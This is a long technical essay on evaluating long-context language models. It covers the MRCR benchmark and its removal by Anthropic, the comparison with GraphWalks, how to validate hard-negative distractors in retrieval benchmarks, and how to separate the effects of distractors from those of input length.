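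Reasoning effort may also explain why Claude Opus 4.7 did so much worse than the model it replaced. Epsilla (2026), a software vendor promoting its own product, reported an even larger fall, from 78.3% to 32.2%, probably for inputs of a million tokens, and called it a fatal flaw for legal and financial work. Mowshowitz understood that Opus 4.6 got its score when allowed a very large amount of reasoning before answering, which Opus 4.7 did not support. That is plausible, because a model with enough room to reason can list every tapir poem it finds and count them. Wang and Sun found no benefit from reasoning in 2025, but their task had thousands of entries, and the reasoning models ran out of space at around 100 updates per key. Listing eight poems is much easier. If Mowshowitz is right, the 33-point fall at 256,000 tokens partly reflects a change in how much the model reasoned, so it is a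 poor measure of how well the model can find things.

In April 2026 Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that the company was phasing out MRCR but had kept it "for scientific honesty" in the Opus 4.7 system card, the document that reports the model's test results and risks. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the card for its Mythos Preview model, and Cherny said the company would also leave it out for future models. Anthropic prefers GraphWalks, which OpenAI released on the same day as its own version of MRCR. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it described the model's long-context ability using long-running tasks in which the model works from its own notes.

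OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra leaves the MRCR cells blank for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, as one would expect after Cherny's announcement. The cells for Gemini 3.8 Flash are also blank, so the table can't be used to compare the three developers' models on this test.

### Are piles of near-copies realistic?

Cherny gave two reasons for dropping MRCR. The first is that it works by "stacking distractors to trick the model", which is not how people use long contexts. The second is that Anthropic cares more about applied ability than about retrieving needles, and GraphWalks is a better signal of applied reasoning.

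There is reason to be suspicious of this criticism, since it came just as Anthropic's score had fallen sharply. OpenAI has an interest too, as it wrote the test and now leads on it. Still, there is some evidence for the criticism. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reported that Opus 4.7 scored 80.6% on a document-reasoning test, up from 57.1%, while its MRCR score fell by a third. Cherny also wrote that the model did very well on long-context coding in internal tests, but gave no figures. If a model can get much worse at finding the third poem while getting better at working with documents, its MRCR score is a poor guide to how well it works with documents.

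This test is useful because near-copies are common in practice. Wang and Sun mention streams of sensor readings, amended legal ledgers, and long chains of reasoning that change the same variable many times. A coding agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again has several versions of that file in its context, and only the last one is current. An assistant in a long conversation may have to remember that the user changed the date of a trip twice. In all of these cases, picking the wrong copy is an error with practical consequences.

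These cases resemble the test that asks for the latest value more than they resemble MRCR. People often need the current version and sometimes the one before it, but they rarely need the sixth of eight riddles about cars. Real versions also tend to carry dates, file names or version numbers, so a model can use those instead of counting. MRCR removes all such cues, which makes it a cleaner test of tracking order, but Cherny is right that it is less realistic.

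GraphWalks is not obviously more realistic. It fills the input with a directed graph, written as a long list of links between nodes named by meaningless strings of letters and digits. The model starts from one node, follows the links outwards for a set number of steps, and lists the nodes it reaches. Nobody uses long contexts like this either. Its distractors are also near-copies, since every line has the same form. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortens the inputs of both tests and counts every GraphWalks link that the search cannot reach as a distractor.

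The better argument for GraphWalks is that it tests reasoning. OpenAI explains that a person could solve an MRCR problem in one read-through, but not a GraphWalks problem, because each step depends on the last. GraphWalks also still leaves room for improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% on one version with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. The two tests measure different things, so a developer that replaces MRCR with GraphWalks stops reporting on the ability that MRCR measures.

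### Training on the format

MRCR's format is simple to reproduce, and researchers have started to train models on it. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built about 14,000 long-context training examples, including 1,500 in a set called MultiNeedle, which follows MRCR. Language models write several conversations on each of many topics, a program shuffles them into one long text, and the model being trained has to return the K-th conversation on a given topic. The other seven sets include paraphrased needles, questions that need several documents, and mathematics problems whose numbers are scattered through a long story.

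Xu and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen3 family with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times, and each attempt earns a reward r. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to (r − mean)/standard deviation, calculated over the eight rewards. For MultiNeedle, the reward is the share of the words in the right conversation that occur in the model's answer. This is looser than MRCR's scoring, since a model that copied out every conversation on the topic would get the full reward. The researchers found a similar loophole in another of their sets and used an LLM judge for that set, but kept the word-overlap reward for MultiNeedle.

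The full recipe raised the average score on seven other long-context benchmarks by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points for the three models. MRCR was not among the seven, so these gains cannot come from training on MRCR's format. To see which data mattered, Xu and colleagues also trained the smallest model briefly on parts of the recipe. In the table, "Retrieval" means MultiNeedle plus the paraphrased needles.

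| Training data | Average of seven | LongBench v2 | AA-LCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrieval only | 55.8 | 44.8 | 32.3 | 45.9 |
| Everything except retrieval | 56.0 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 50.1 |
| Everything | 57.6 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 51.3 |

Retrieval training alone helped on average, including on LongBench v2, which uses long real documents. But it lowered scores on GraphWalks and on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long inputs. Adding it to the rest of the recipe gained 1.6 points. These are small differences from one small model, and the table doesn't show the effects of MultiNeedle and the paraphrased needles separately. Still, the drop on GraphWalks fits the idea that finding and reasoning are different skills, and practice at one need not improve the other.

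OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.1 to ignore distractors, without giving details of the data. A developer can prepare a model for MRCR without the published test questions, because a short program can generate any number of new conversations with the same structure. Checking the training data for leaked test questions would not catch this. So a high MRCR score could mean either that a model is good at telling versions apart in general or that it has learned a routine for numbered requests in chat logs.

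A tester can tell these apart by changing the surface of the task and keeping its structure. For example, the tester could replace the poems with successive drafts of a contract and ask for the second-to-last draft, or replace them with letters and replies and ask for the reply that came just after the letter about erasers. The input should keep the same length and the same number of copies. If a model that scores 96% on poems does much worse on the new task, part of its score came from the format.

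## Checking that distractors are really wrong

The builder of an MRCR-style test knows which replies are wrong because a program generated the conversation and recorded the order of the replies. Passages from a retriever or a language model come with no such record. A search for text that resembles the gold evidence also returns text that answers the question, so someone has to check whether each candidate does. Usually another language model does the checking, and it makes mistakes too.

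### Sorting the nearest documents

Lin and colleagues made this check a formal stage in building EverMemBench-S, the benchmark behind the Alex question, and called it collision testing. They gathered 160,280 documents and 39,860 test items from nine public long-context benchmarks and rewrote each item as a question, an answer and the document needed to answer it, but few items survived the process.

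| Stage | What the researchers did | Items left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Put all items into one format | 39,860 | – |
| Human screening | Removed ambiguous questions, unsupported answers and mismatched documents | 9,621 | 24% |
| Multi-document synthesis | Reworked questions so that many need several documents | 3,457 | 36% |
| Deduplication and calibration | Removed near-duplicates and adjusted difficulty, using an embedding model | 882 | 26% |
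| Collision testing | Compared each question with its nearest documents | 483 | 55% |

In the synthesis stage, the researchers cut the gold document for 7,509 of the screened items into pieces, so that no single piece was enough to answer the question. For the other 2,112, they retrieved similar documents from the collection and rewrote the question so that answering it also required some of those. People had screened the questions only before this rewriting. Reviewers later rated a random sample for completeness and correctness, but the paper does not report the ratings.

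For collision testing, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved the documents nearest in meaning to each remaining item, excluding those already in the gold set. A language model then compared each retrieved document with the question, the answer and the gold evidence, and labelled it a conflict, a hard negative or a false negative. In the Alex example, the record of a $100k salary from TechCorp in 2023 is a conflict, so the whole question is dropped. The 2022 total is a hard negative and stays as a distractor. The tax return is a false negative and is added to the gold set.

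This stage removed 399 of the 882 questions, or 45%. The paper does not give the reasons for each removal, but only a conflict label discards a question, so most of them probably had one. If the labels were right, nearly half the questions would have had contradictory evidence somewhere in the collection without this stage. But the model may have labelled some passages as contradictory when they were not. For example, it could have mistaken Alex's 2022 total for a rival answer to the 2023 question. Mistakes like that remove the questions with the most confusing neighbours, which are the ones a distractor test most needs.

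Adding false negatives to the gold set causes a different problem. EverMemBench-S scores a retriever by the share of a question's gold documents that appear in its top ten results and, for questions with several gold documents, by whether all of them appear there. Suppose the tax return is added to a gold set containing the two pay records. A retriever that returns both pay records has found enough to answer the question, but it scores two thirds on the first measure and fails the second. The builder can avoid this by recording each sufficient set of documents (here, both pay records or the tax return alone) and giving full credit for any complete set.

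### Which documents the search returns

Collision testing can only check the documents that the search retrieves. Lin and colleagues retrieved the top k documents for each item but don't give the value of k. Any document ranked below the cut-off goes unchecked and remains a distractor, even if it answers the question. The collection has 160,280 documents, so checking the top five could miss answers that checking the top hundred might catch.

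Other researchers do state how far down the ranking they checked. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) re-examines two Chinese medical benchmarks by having GPT-4o grade the 50 documents nearest to each query. GPT-4o judged many documents relevant that were not in the original labels. Fifty may not be enough either, but readers at least know what was checked. A benchmark builder could also keep checking until, say, 20 documents in a row are irrelevant, and report the rank of the last relevant one.

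The choice of retriever matters as much as the depth. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested four retrievers of increasing quality on 858 questions from RECOR, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations whose collections include hard negatives mined for each question. They measured quality by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. For each retriever, they looked at the questions for which none of the top five documents was gold. According to the benchmark's labels, those documents don't contain the answer, but phi-4, an open language model, often found it in them.

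| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Sets of five without a gold document | Share of those that contain the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, current question only | 0.18 | 72% | 28% |
| BM25 with the conversation history | 0.44 | 35% | 45% |
| BM25 with model-expanded queries | 0.55 | 23% | 68% |
| The same plus an embedding model | 0.59 | 18% | 72% |

With the expanded queries, 41% of these answers were in a document that the builders had mined as a hard negative for the same question. One question was why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. A document labelled as a negative explains that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose, in a passage that appears word for word in the gold document. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 sets without knowing which retriever had produced them, and its labels showed the same trend. Excluding partial cases, it found the answer in 30% of the weakest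 retriever's sets without gold documents and in 79% of the strongest retriever's.

These rates cover only the top five documents for questions where the retriever missed the gold evidence, so they don't apply to distractors in general. But a test builder who wants hard distractors takes them from the top of the ranking, where these false negatives were.

EverMemBench-S used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to help choose the questions and to find the documents for checking, then tested it against other retrievers on the finished benchmark. Qwen came first or joint first on two of the three retrieval measures at every reported size. Its role in building the benchmark could have raised its scores. When Qwen found an unlabelled document with the answer, the checker could add that document to the gold set, and Qwen would get credit for retrieving it. When another retriever found one that Qwen ranked low, the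 document stayed a distractor, and the other retriever got no credit. Qwen's role could also have lowered its scores if calibration removed questions that were easy for Qwen. The paper does not explain how calibration worked, so the size and direction of the net effect are unknown. On the full collection, Qwen retrieved 68.2% of the gold documents in its top ten and the best model from another family retrieved 65.7%, a gap that this bias could explain.

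Lin and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on one model and suggest mining with several retrievers. Kochergin and Konovalov report that the organisers of MTRAG, another conversational benchmark, concede that it is probably biased toward the retriever they used to build it. A builder can reduce this bias by checking the combined top results of BM25 and of embedding models from at least two developers, and by excluding those models from the final ranking or marking them there.

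### Searching whole documents for leaks

Documents in EverMemBench-S average about 2,000 tokens, which a model can read in a single pass. The distractors in *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) were harder to check because they are complete documents of 10 to 40 pages. The team took 270 human-written questions about 85 long documents and gave each document four hard negatives. They searched for candidates on the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for research papers, and used keyword web searches for product manuals, financial reports and court filings.

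The main check looked for leaks, meaning distractors that give away the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer the question using only the candidate's title and abstract, and could reply that they were insufficient. If it answered, a second call compared its answer with the correct one, and the researchers removed the candidate if the two matched. A Claude model then rated the remaining candidates on subject, leakage and document type, and the researchers replaced the weak ones.

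Every distractor in the final set also had to pass two automatic checks. The first required its word overlap with the source document to be below 0.45, measured by the Jaccard index (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two texts). A rule like this excludes near-duplicates such as the 2022 and 2023 versions of Alex's salary record, which share nine of eleven words, an overlap of 0.82. The second check searched for the answer as a string of text, skipping short words and small numbers because they would match almost anything.

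After the model-based filtering, people reviewed 274 items and flagged 42 (15%) for repair. They looked for leaks, duplicate distractors, distractors that were off topic or too obvious, questions that general knowledge could answer, and questions that the source document did not answer. Luo and colleagues do not give separate counts for each fault, so the leak rate is unknown.

The documents have a median length of 23 pages, so the title-and-abstract check covers only a small part of each. It will miss an answer on page 17, and the string search will find that answer only if the wording is the same. The search would not match "14%" with "one in seven", and it skips answers like "5" entirely. Those cases depend on the reviewers, who would have had to read about 90 pages of distractors per question to be sure. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), which also mines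 similar papers through Semantic Scholar, instead has a long-context reasoning model read each candidate's full text, which takes more compute.

MUDDLE's leak check also has no equivalent of the conflict label. It removes a candidate if the model's answer matches the correct one and keeps it if the answer differs. Most of the candidates it keeps are good hard negatives, such as last year's report giving last year's figure. But someone writing a question about a single report may leave out the company's name. If another company's report is then added, "What was total revenue in 2023?" has two defensible answers. The $100k salary record would pass this check too, since it leads to $130k instead of $150k. The human reviewers might have caught such cases, but contradictions were not on their list of faults. A builder could improve the check by having a person decide whether each document that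 yields a different answer is a hard negative or a conflict.

### How far models and people agree

Both teams relied on language models for most of the reading. To check how well models do this, researchers compare the models' labels with people's, usually using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

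*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) reports encouraging agreement between the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and the majority of seven people, who gave the same relevance label to 91.3% of 150 query-document pairs. If most documents are irrelevant, two careless labellers will often agree by accident, and chance agreement here is about 69%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.913 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or 0.72. The seven people reached only 0.61 among themselves on a related version of kappa, so some of the disagreement comes from the documents and not from the model.

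In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement when they looked specifically for false negatives. They were cleaning training data for retrievers, in which each question comes with a right passage and up to ten hard negatives. A model copies out any words in each passage that answer the question or help to answer it, or reports that there are none. It then ranks the extracts against the one from the right passage. The researchers relabel a hard negative as a right passage if its extract ranks higher, drop it as ambiguous if its extract ranks lower, and keep it as a negative only if it has no extract. Having the model copy out its evidence would help test builders too, because a person can check a quotation much faster than a whole document.

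Two people judged 500 pairs of a question and a hard negative without seeing the model's labels, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Model | Kappa with people | Hard negatives relabelled as right, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.312 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.341 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.373 | 1.6 |

The researchers chose the sample so that every question had at least one passage that the model had relabelled, which probably made the pairs harder than average. A random sample would probably give higher kappas, but a collision test has to get difficult pairs right. The smallest model relabelled almost twice as many passages as the largest, so the number of false negatives a builder finds could vary almost twofold with the choice of checker. Relabelling too many passages also harms a test, because it removes good distractors and can put wrong passages into the gold set.

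One way to save money is to have a cheap model read everything and a better one reread only what the cheap one flags. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on similar training data in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*. GPT-4o confirmed 83% of the questions that GPT-4o-mini had flagged in MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, but only 42% in HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. On 670 pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with human judgments (kappa) was 10 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The second reading removes false alarms, but it cannot recover a false negative that the cheap model missed, because the cheap model never passes that passage on.

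Kappa counts wrongly passed and wrongly rejected items equally, but a test builder mainly wants to know how many bad items got through. *RARE* (2026), a framework for building retrieval tests on repetitive collections such as patents, reports enough data to calculate this. Eight researchers judged 480 items from two filtering stages, half of which a model had passed and half of which it had rejected. Only 57.5% and 50.8% of the rejections were right. The paper argues that losing some valid content is better than keeping flawed questions, and it reports that false negatives (here, flawed items that the model passed) made up only 4.2% of the total. But the total includes the rejected items, which would never enter a benchmark. Of the items that passed, 8 of 120 were flawed at one stage and 12 of 120 at the other, or 7% and 10%. These filters judged pieces of information and questions, not distractors,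 so the rates may not carry over, but they show that a strict model can wrongly reject many items and still pass some flawed ones.

### How a small error rate spreads

Even a low rate of missed false negatives can affect many questions, because each question has many distractors. If each of a question's n distractors independently has a probability p of being a missed false negative, the chance that at least one of them answers the question is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 20, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

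| Share of distractors that answer the question | 4 distractors | 20 distractors | 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |

To keep the share of affected questions under 5%, a builder with 20 distractors per question needs an error rate below about 0.26%, or one distractor in 390. With 100 distractors, the limit is about one in 1,950.

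The formula assumes that false negatives are spread evenly and independently, but some facts appear in many documents and others in only one. In Thakur and colleagues' data, 23% of the affected questions had three or more false negatives, whereas independence would predict less than 15%. This clustering concentrates the false negatives in fewer questions. With a 1% false-negative rate and 20 distractors per question, only about 5% of questions would have any false negatives if they always came in groups of four. The rate also depends heavily on the source. By the paper's counts, GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 67% of the MS MARCO questions (the text gives 56%) and for about 3% of those in SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers.

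Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MRMR*, measured by hand the rate of false negatives (relevant documents labelled as irrelevant) in a benchmark for retrieving documents with text and images in expert fields. On the part that draws on web pages, they had kept a retrieved document only if GPT-5 and a human expert agreed about its relevance, which removed 30% to 60% of the documents, depending on the field. For each of two kinds of task, they then audited 120 documents that a strong retriever had ranked highly. They found three false negatives in one group (2.5%) and four in the other (3.3%).

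Zhang and colleagues call this level of noise insignificant. That may be right for ranking retrievers, but if each question had 20 distractors with these error rates, 40% to 49% of the questions would have at least one mislabelled distractor. The samples are also small, so 3 errors in 120 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%. The rate among distractors must be somewhat higher than the published one, because some of the 120 documents were already labelled relevant in the benchmark. The audit also used the best multimodal retriever, which scored 48.1, while a text retriever working from image captions scored 54.1. Given Kochergin and Konovalov's results, the better retriever might have found more mislabelled documents.

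An audit that finds no relevant distractors may not rule out a substantial error rate. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tests how retrieval systems cope with collections of up to 200,000 documents. It audits its distractors by having a Claude model judge 100 pairs of a question and a supposedly irrelevant document. The model judged none of the documents relevant and nine partially relevant. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 0%. That interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, and drawing from 100 zeros can only produce zeros. When an event doesn't occur in N trials, the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at about 3/N. The true rate could therefore be 3%, in which case about 46% of questions with 20 distractors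 would have at least one that is actually relevant.

Levy and colleagues also point out that, with a single model as the auditor, the result depends on how many false negatives that model can recognise. If it recognises half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6%. The way the researchers paired documents with questions also made false negatives unlikely. They sampled documents first, then matched half with random questions and half with the question that shared the most words. Builders of hard distractors instead start from the question and take its closest documents, where false negatives are much more common. The audit sampled only from the original 5,132 documents, not those added later.

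A false negative, meaning a supposed distractor that actually answers the question, can raise the score when only the final answer counts and lower it when the model must cite the gold passage. The error is systematic, so adding more questions does not average it out. Comparisons between hard negatives and random distractors are affected most, because nearly all the false negatives will be among the hard negatives. This makes hard negatives look less harmful than they are when only the final answer is scored, and more harmful when the model must cite the gold passage.

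### Testing the checker

A builder can measure a checker's errors before relying on it by running it on documents whose labels are known, as Kochergin and Konovalov did. On the gold documents, phi-4 failed to find the answer in 59 of 858 cases (7%) and Qwen3-14B in 56. On documents from another conversation in the same field, which should not have contained the answer, phi-4 reported finding one in 35 cases, Qwen3-14B in none, and four smaller models in 7% to 31%. A model that misses the answer in 7% of the gold sets will also miss some distractors that contain it, probably a larger share, since an answer in a distractor is often incidental to what the passage is about. Phi-4 named only about half of the near-verbatim copies of gold documents as evidence. A string-matching program would catch those copies, so the builder should run one before using a model.

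Another test is to remove the gold evidence and ask a model to answer from the distractors alone. Kochergin and Konovalov did this with Qwen3-4B. When phi-4 had found an answer in the supposedly useless documents, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 62% to 67% of the time. When phi-4 had found none, Qwen3-4B was still right 23% to 30% of the time, which suggests that phi-4 missed some answers. With no documents, Qwen3-4B was right only 1% of the time, but it abstained in 99% of those cases, as instructed, so this figure may understate how often it could answer without documents. Unrelated documents of the same length would make a better baseline, because the model would then have something to read in both conditions.

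This test can also catch distractors that give the answer only when combined, which collision testing is likely to miss. A checker that examines one document at a time will pass "Alex's 2022 total income was $140k", and it may also pass "Alex's income rose by $10k in 2023". Together they give Alex's 2023 income, $150k. A model that reads all the distractors at once can add the two figures, so a correct answer without the gold evidence is a reason to recheck that question.

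After these tests, people should still audit a random sample of the distractors that passed, each paired with its question. By the 3/N rule, a builder needs about 300 pairs with no false negatives to claim an error rate below 1%. If each question has 20 distractors, claiming that fewer than 5% of questions are affected takes about 1,200 such pairs.

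## Separating the effect of distractors from the effect of length

Even when every distractor is really wrong, a lower score can have more than one cause. Suppose a model answers the Alex question correctly from the two gold passages but wrongly once the builder adds 20 hard negatives. The hard negatives may have misled it, but the input has also grown from two passages to 22, the gold passages may now be far from the question, and the model has to find them among the others. Adding 20 passages about the town library, which don't resemble the gold evidence, would have caused the same changes.

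Test builders can separate the two effects by running the same questions on three inputs: the gold evidence alone, the gold evidence with random distractors, and the gold evidence with the same number of hard negatives, matched in length to the random distractors. The drop in score from the first input to the second estimates the effect of length. Any further drop on the third estimates the effect of the hard negatives' resemblance to relevant text.

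### Random documents of the same length

Luo and colleagues designed MUDDLE around this comparison. Each of its 270 questions comes in five versions: the source document alone, the source with two or four hard negatives, and the source with two or four random documents. The random documents are hard negatives mined for other questions, so they come from the same kinds of sources and have similar page counts. The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marked correct.

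| Input | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document alone | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| With 2 random documents | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| With 2 hard negatives | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| With 4 random documents | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| With 4 hard negatives | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Adding four hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 5.6 points, while adding four random documents lowered it by 1.5, so the other 4.1 points come from the hard negatives' resemblance to relevant documents rather than from added length. With two documents of each kind, the gap was 3.0 points. These gaps are net differences of 11 and 8 questions out of 270, and the difference pooled over both document counts is statistically significant (p = 0.016).

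The other two models don't show the same pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed within 2.2 points of its starting score and did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four random documents. Grok 4.3 did worse with hard negatives than with random documents only when there were four. Averaged over the three models, hard negatives lowered scores by 1.1 points more than random documents did when there were two documents, and by 1.7 points more when there were four. Luo and colleagues based their main claim on GPT-5 mini because its scores varied most between conditions, so the p-value overstates the evidence. If resemblance had no effect on any of the three models, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.016 is about 5%.

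The length matching is also approximate. Luo and colleagues matched page counts, but the pages of the hard negatives held more text, so those inputs had about 11% more characters with two documents and 6% more with four. The extra text probably explains little of the gap. Going from two random documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra text in the hard-negative inputs would lower the score by half a point or less. A test builder can avoid this problem by pairing each hard negative with a random document of nearly the same token count.

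The source document's position also varied, because a program drew it separately for each question and condition. For the same question, the source might come second among the hard negatives and last among the random documents. This favours neither condition on average, but it adds noise to a difference of a few points, and the researchers ran each combination only once. Using the same position in both inputs would avoid this noise and take no extra work.

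### Replacing hard passages with easy ones

In MUDDLE, the random documents come from other topics. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, instead drew both kinds of distractor from a single BM25 ranking. They used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short spans of text in a passage, and cut each passage to 50 words. Every input in the comparison had 20 passages. In the hard condition, these were the gold passage and the 19 wrong passages that BM25 ranked highest. In the control, the researchers kept four of those wrong passages and replaced the other 15 with real passages from far down the ranking. They excluded any distractor that contained the answer verbatim.

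They tested two small open models and scored them by F1 and exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference after minor clean-up).

| Input | Phi-2, exact match | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | 52.5 | 70.4 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| With 19 top-ranked passages | 24.5 | 45.9 | 22.0 | 38.7 |
| With 4 top-ranked and 15 low-ranked passages | 30.5 | 51.6 | 26.5 | 45.5 |

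The hard negatives lowered Phi-2's exact match by 28 points, and replacing most of them with easier passages of the same length restored 6 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). Qwen lost 29.5 points and regained 4.5, with an interval that just includes zero. On F1, both models regained about 23% of their loss, and those intervals exclude zero.

The control doesn't show that length caused the other 22 points of Phi-2's loss, because it still contained four hard negatives. If the first few hard negatives do most of the harm, the control kept much of the loss caused by resemblance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tests whether they do by fixing the input length and changing only the share of hard passages. Phi-2 also had no need to search the gold-only input, which contained a single passage. An input with 19 low-ranked passages and no hard ones would have shown how much of the 22 points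 came from the extra passages alone.

When the researchers used 80-word passages with Qwen, the gain in exact match from easier distractors fell from 4.5 points to zero. They suggest that longer passages keep more of the context that supports the answer, which makes it easier to tell the right passage from the others. A simpler explanation, consistent with the scores, is that the hard negatives did little harm. With 80-word passages, Qwen's exact match was only 31.0 on the gold passage alone and 29.5 with 19 hard negatives, so there were only 1.5 points to regain. Most of the errors occurred even without distractors, probably because the model found it harder to pick out the exact words of the answer. A matched control can detect an effect only if the distractors have lowered the score.

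Repantis and colleagues use a half-life to summarise how quickly a score falls, defined as the number of hard negatives at which the score is half what it was with the gold passage alone. With 79 hard negatives, Qwen's exact match had fallen from 31.0 to 24.0 and its F1 from 57.5 to 41.1, so they report the half-life as more than 79. Each added passage also lengthened the input, so the half-life combines the effects of resemblance and length.

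### Can length lower a score by itself?

These controls attribute the drop in performance with random distractors to length, but unrelated text might also distract the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove that possibility. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the beginning of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between them. The problems were grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and a simple task of adding up three of 50 listed variables.

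The experiment used three kinds of filler, each meant to distract less than the one before: Paul Graham's essays, blank spaces, and text that the model could not see. A mask hid this text by setting its attention weights to zero. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. The hidden tokens still counted towards position, so a gap of up to 30,000 positions with no visible text separated the evidence from the question. The table shows how many points accuracy changed with that gap.

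| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap | Change at 30,000 | Mistral-7B, no gap | Change at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| Arithmetic | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Accuracy fell in every case, even though the model could see no irrelevant text. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, even when a model retrieves the evidence perfectly. To check retrieval, they asked the models to repeat the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama did this without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, while its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. But the recitation was a separate run, so it shows that the model could find the evidence when told to copy it, not that it found the evidence while solving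 the problem.

The worked example looks like a failure to use the evidence. The problem sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 is 100 and then that it did not have the value of x2.

Even blank spaces can lower a model's accuracy. With 30,000 of them, a Claude model's accuracy on multiple choice dropped by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model probably refused many questions or answered them in the wrong form. The other two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, lost at most 7 points at that length, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on arithmetic. Claude's figures for adding variables are identical to its figures for programming at every length, which looks like a copying error and is a reason for some caution about the table of commercial models.

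Du and colleagues also moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces in front of both. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. The distance between evidence and question therefore can't be the only cause, though an input that opens with thousands of spaces is unlike almost anything in a model's training data.

One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text, then answer from the copy in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the arithmetic problems, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose 5.6 points with no filler, so the extra step helps a little, but most of the gain must come from removing the essays.

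### The same filler, visible and hidden

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the mask caused much of the loss. The experiment hides a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." in a text and asks for the river's code. Each trial uses the same evidence and question in four inputs:

| Input | What surrounds the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | Nothing |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
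| Masked | The same kind of filler, hidden from the model but still counted in positions |
| Competing | Sentences in the same form, such as a code for another object |

The neutral, masked and competing inputs have the same length, with the evidence in the same position. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the model's accuracy was 96% to 99% with the neutral filler visible, depending on the type of filler, and 48% to 54% with it hidden. Hiding the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did not lower it.

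If length were the cause, the visible filler should have hurt at least as much as the hidden filler, because both inputs were the same length and the visible one gave the model more to attend to. So the mask itself must do harm. Liu's explanation is that training never includes a gap of thousands of empty positions. Du and colleagues' own results partly fit this. Llama lost 50 points on programming with hidden filler and 19.4 with visible spaces, but Mistral lost 15.1 points on arithmetic with hidden filler and 30 with visible spaces.

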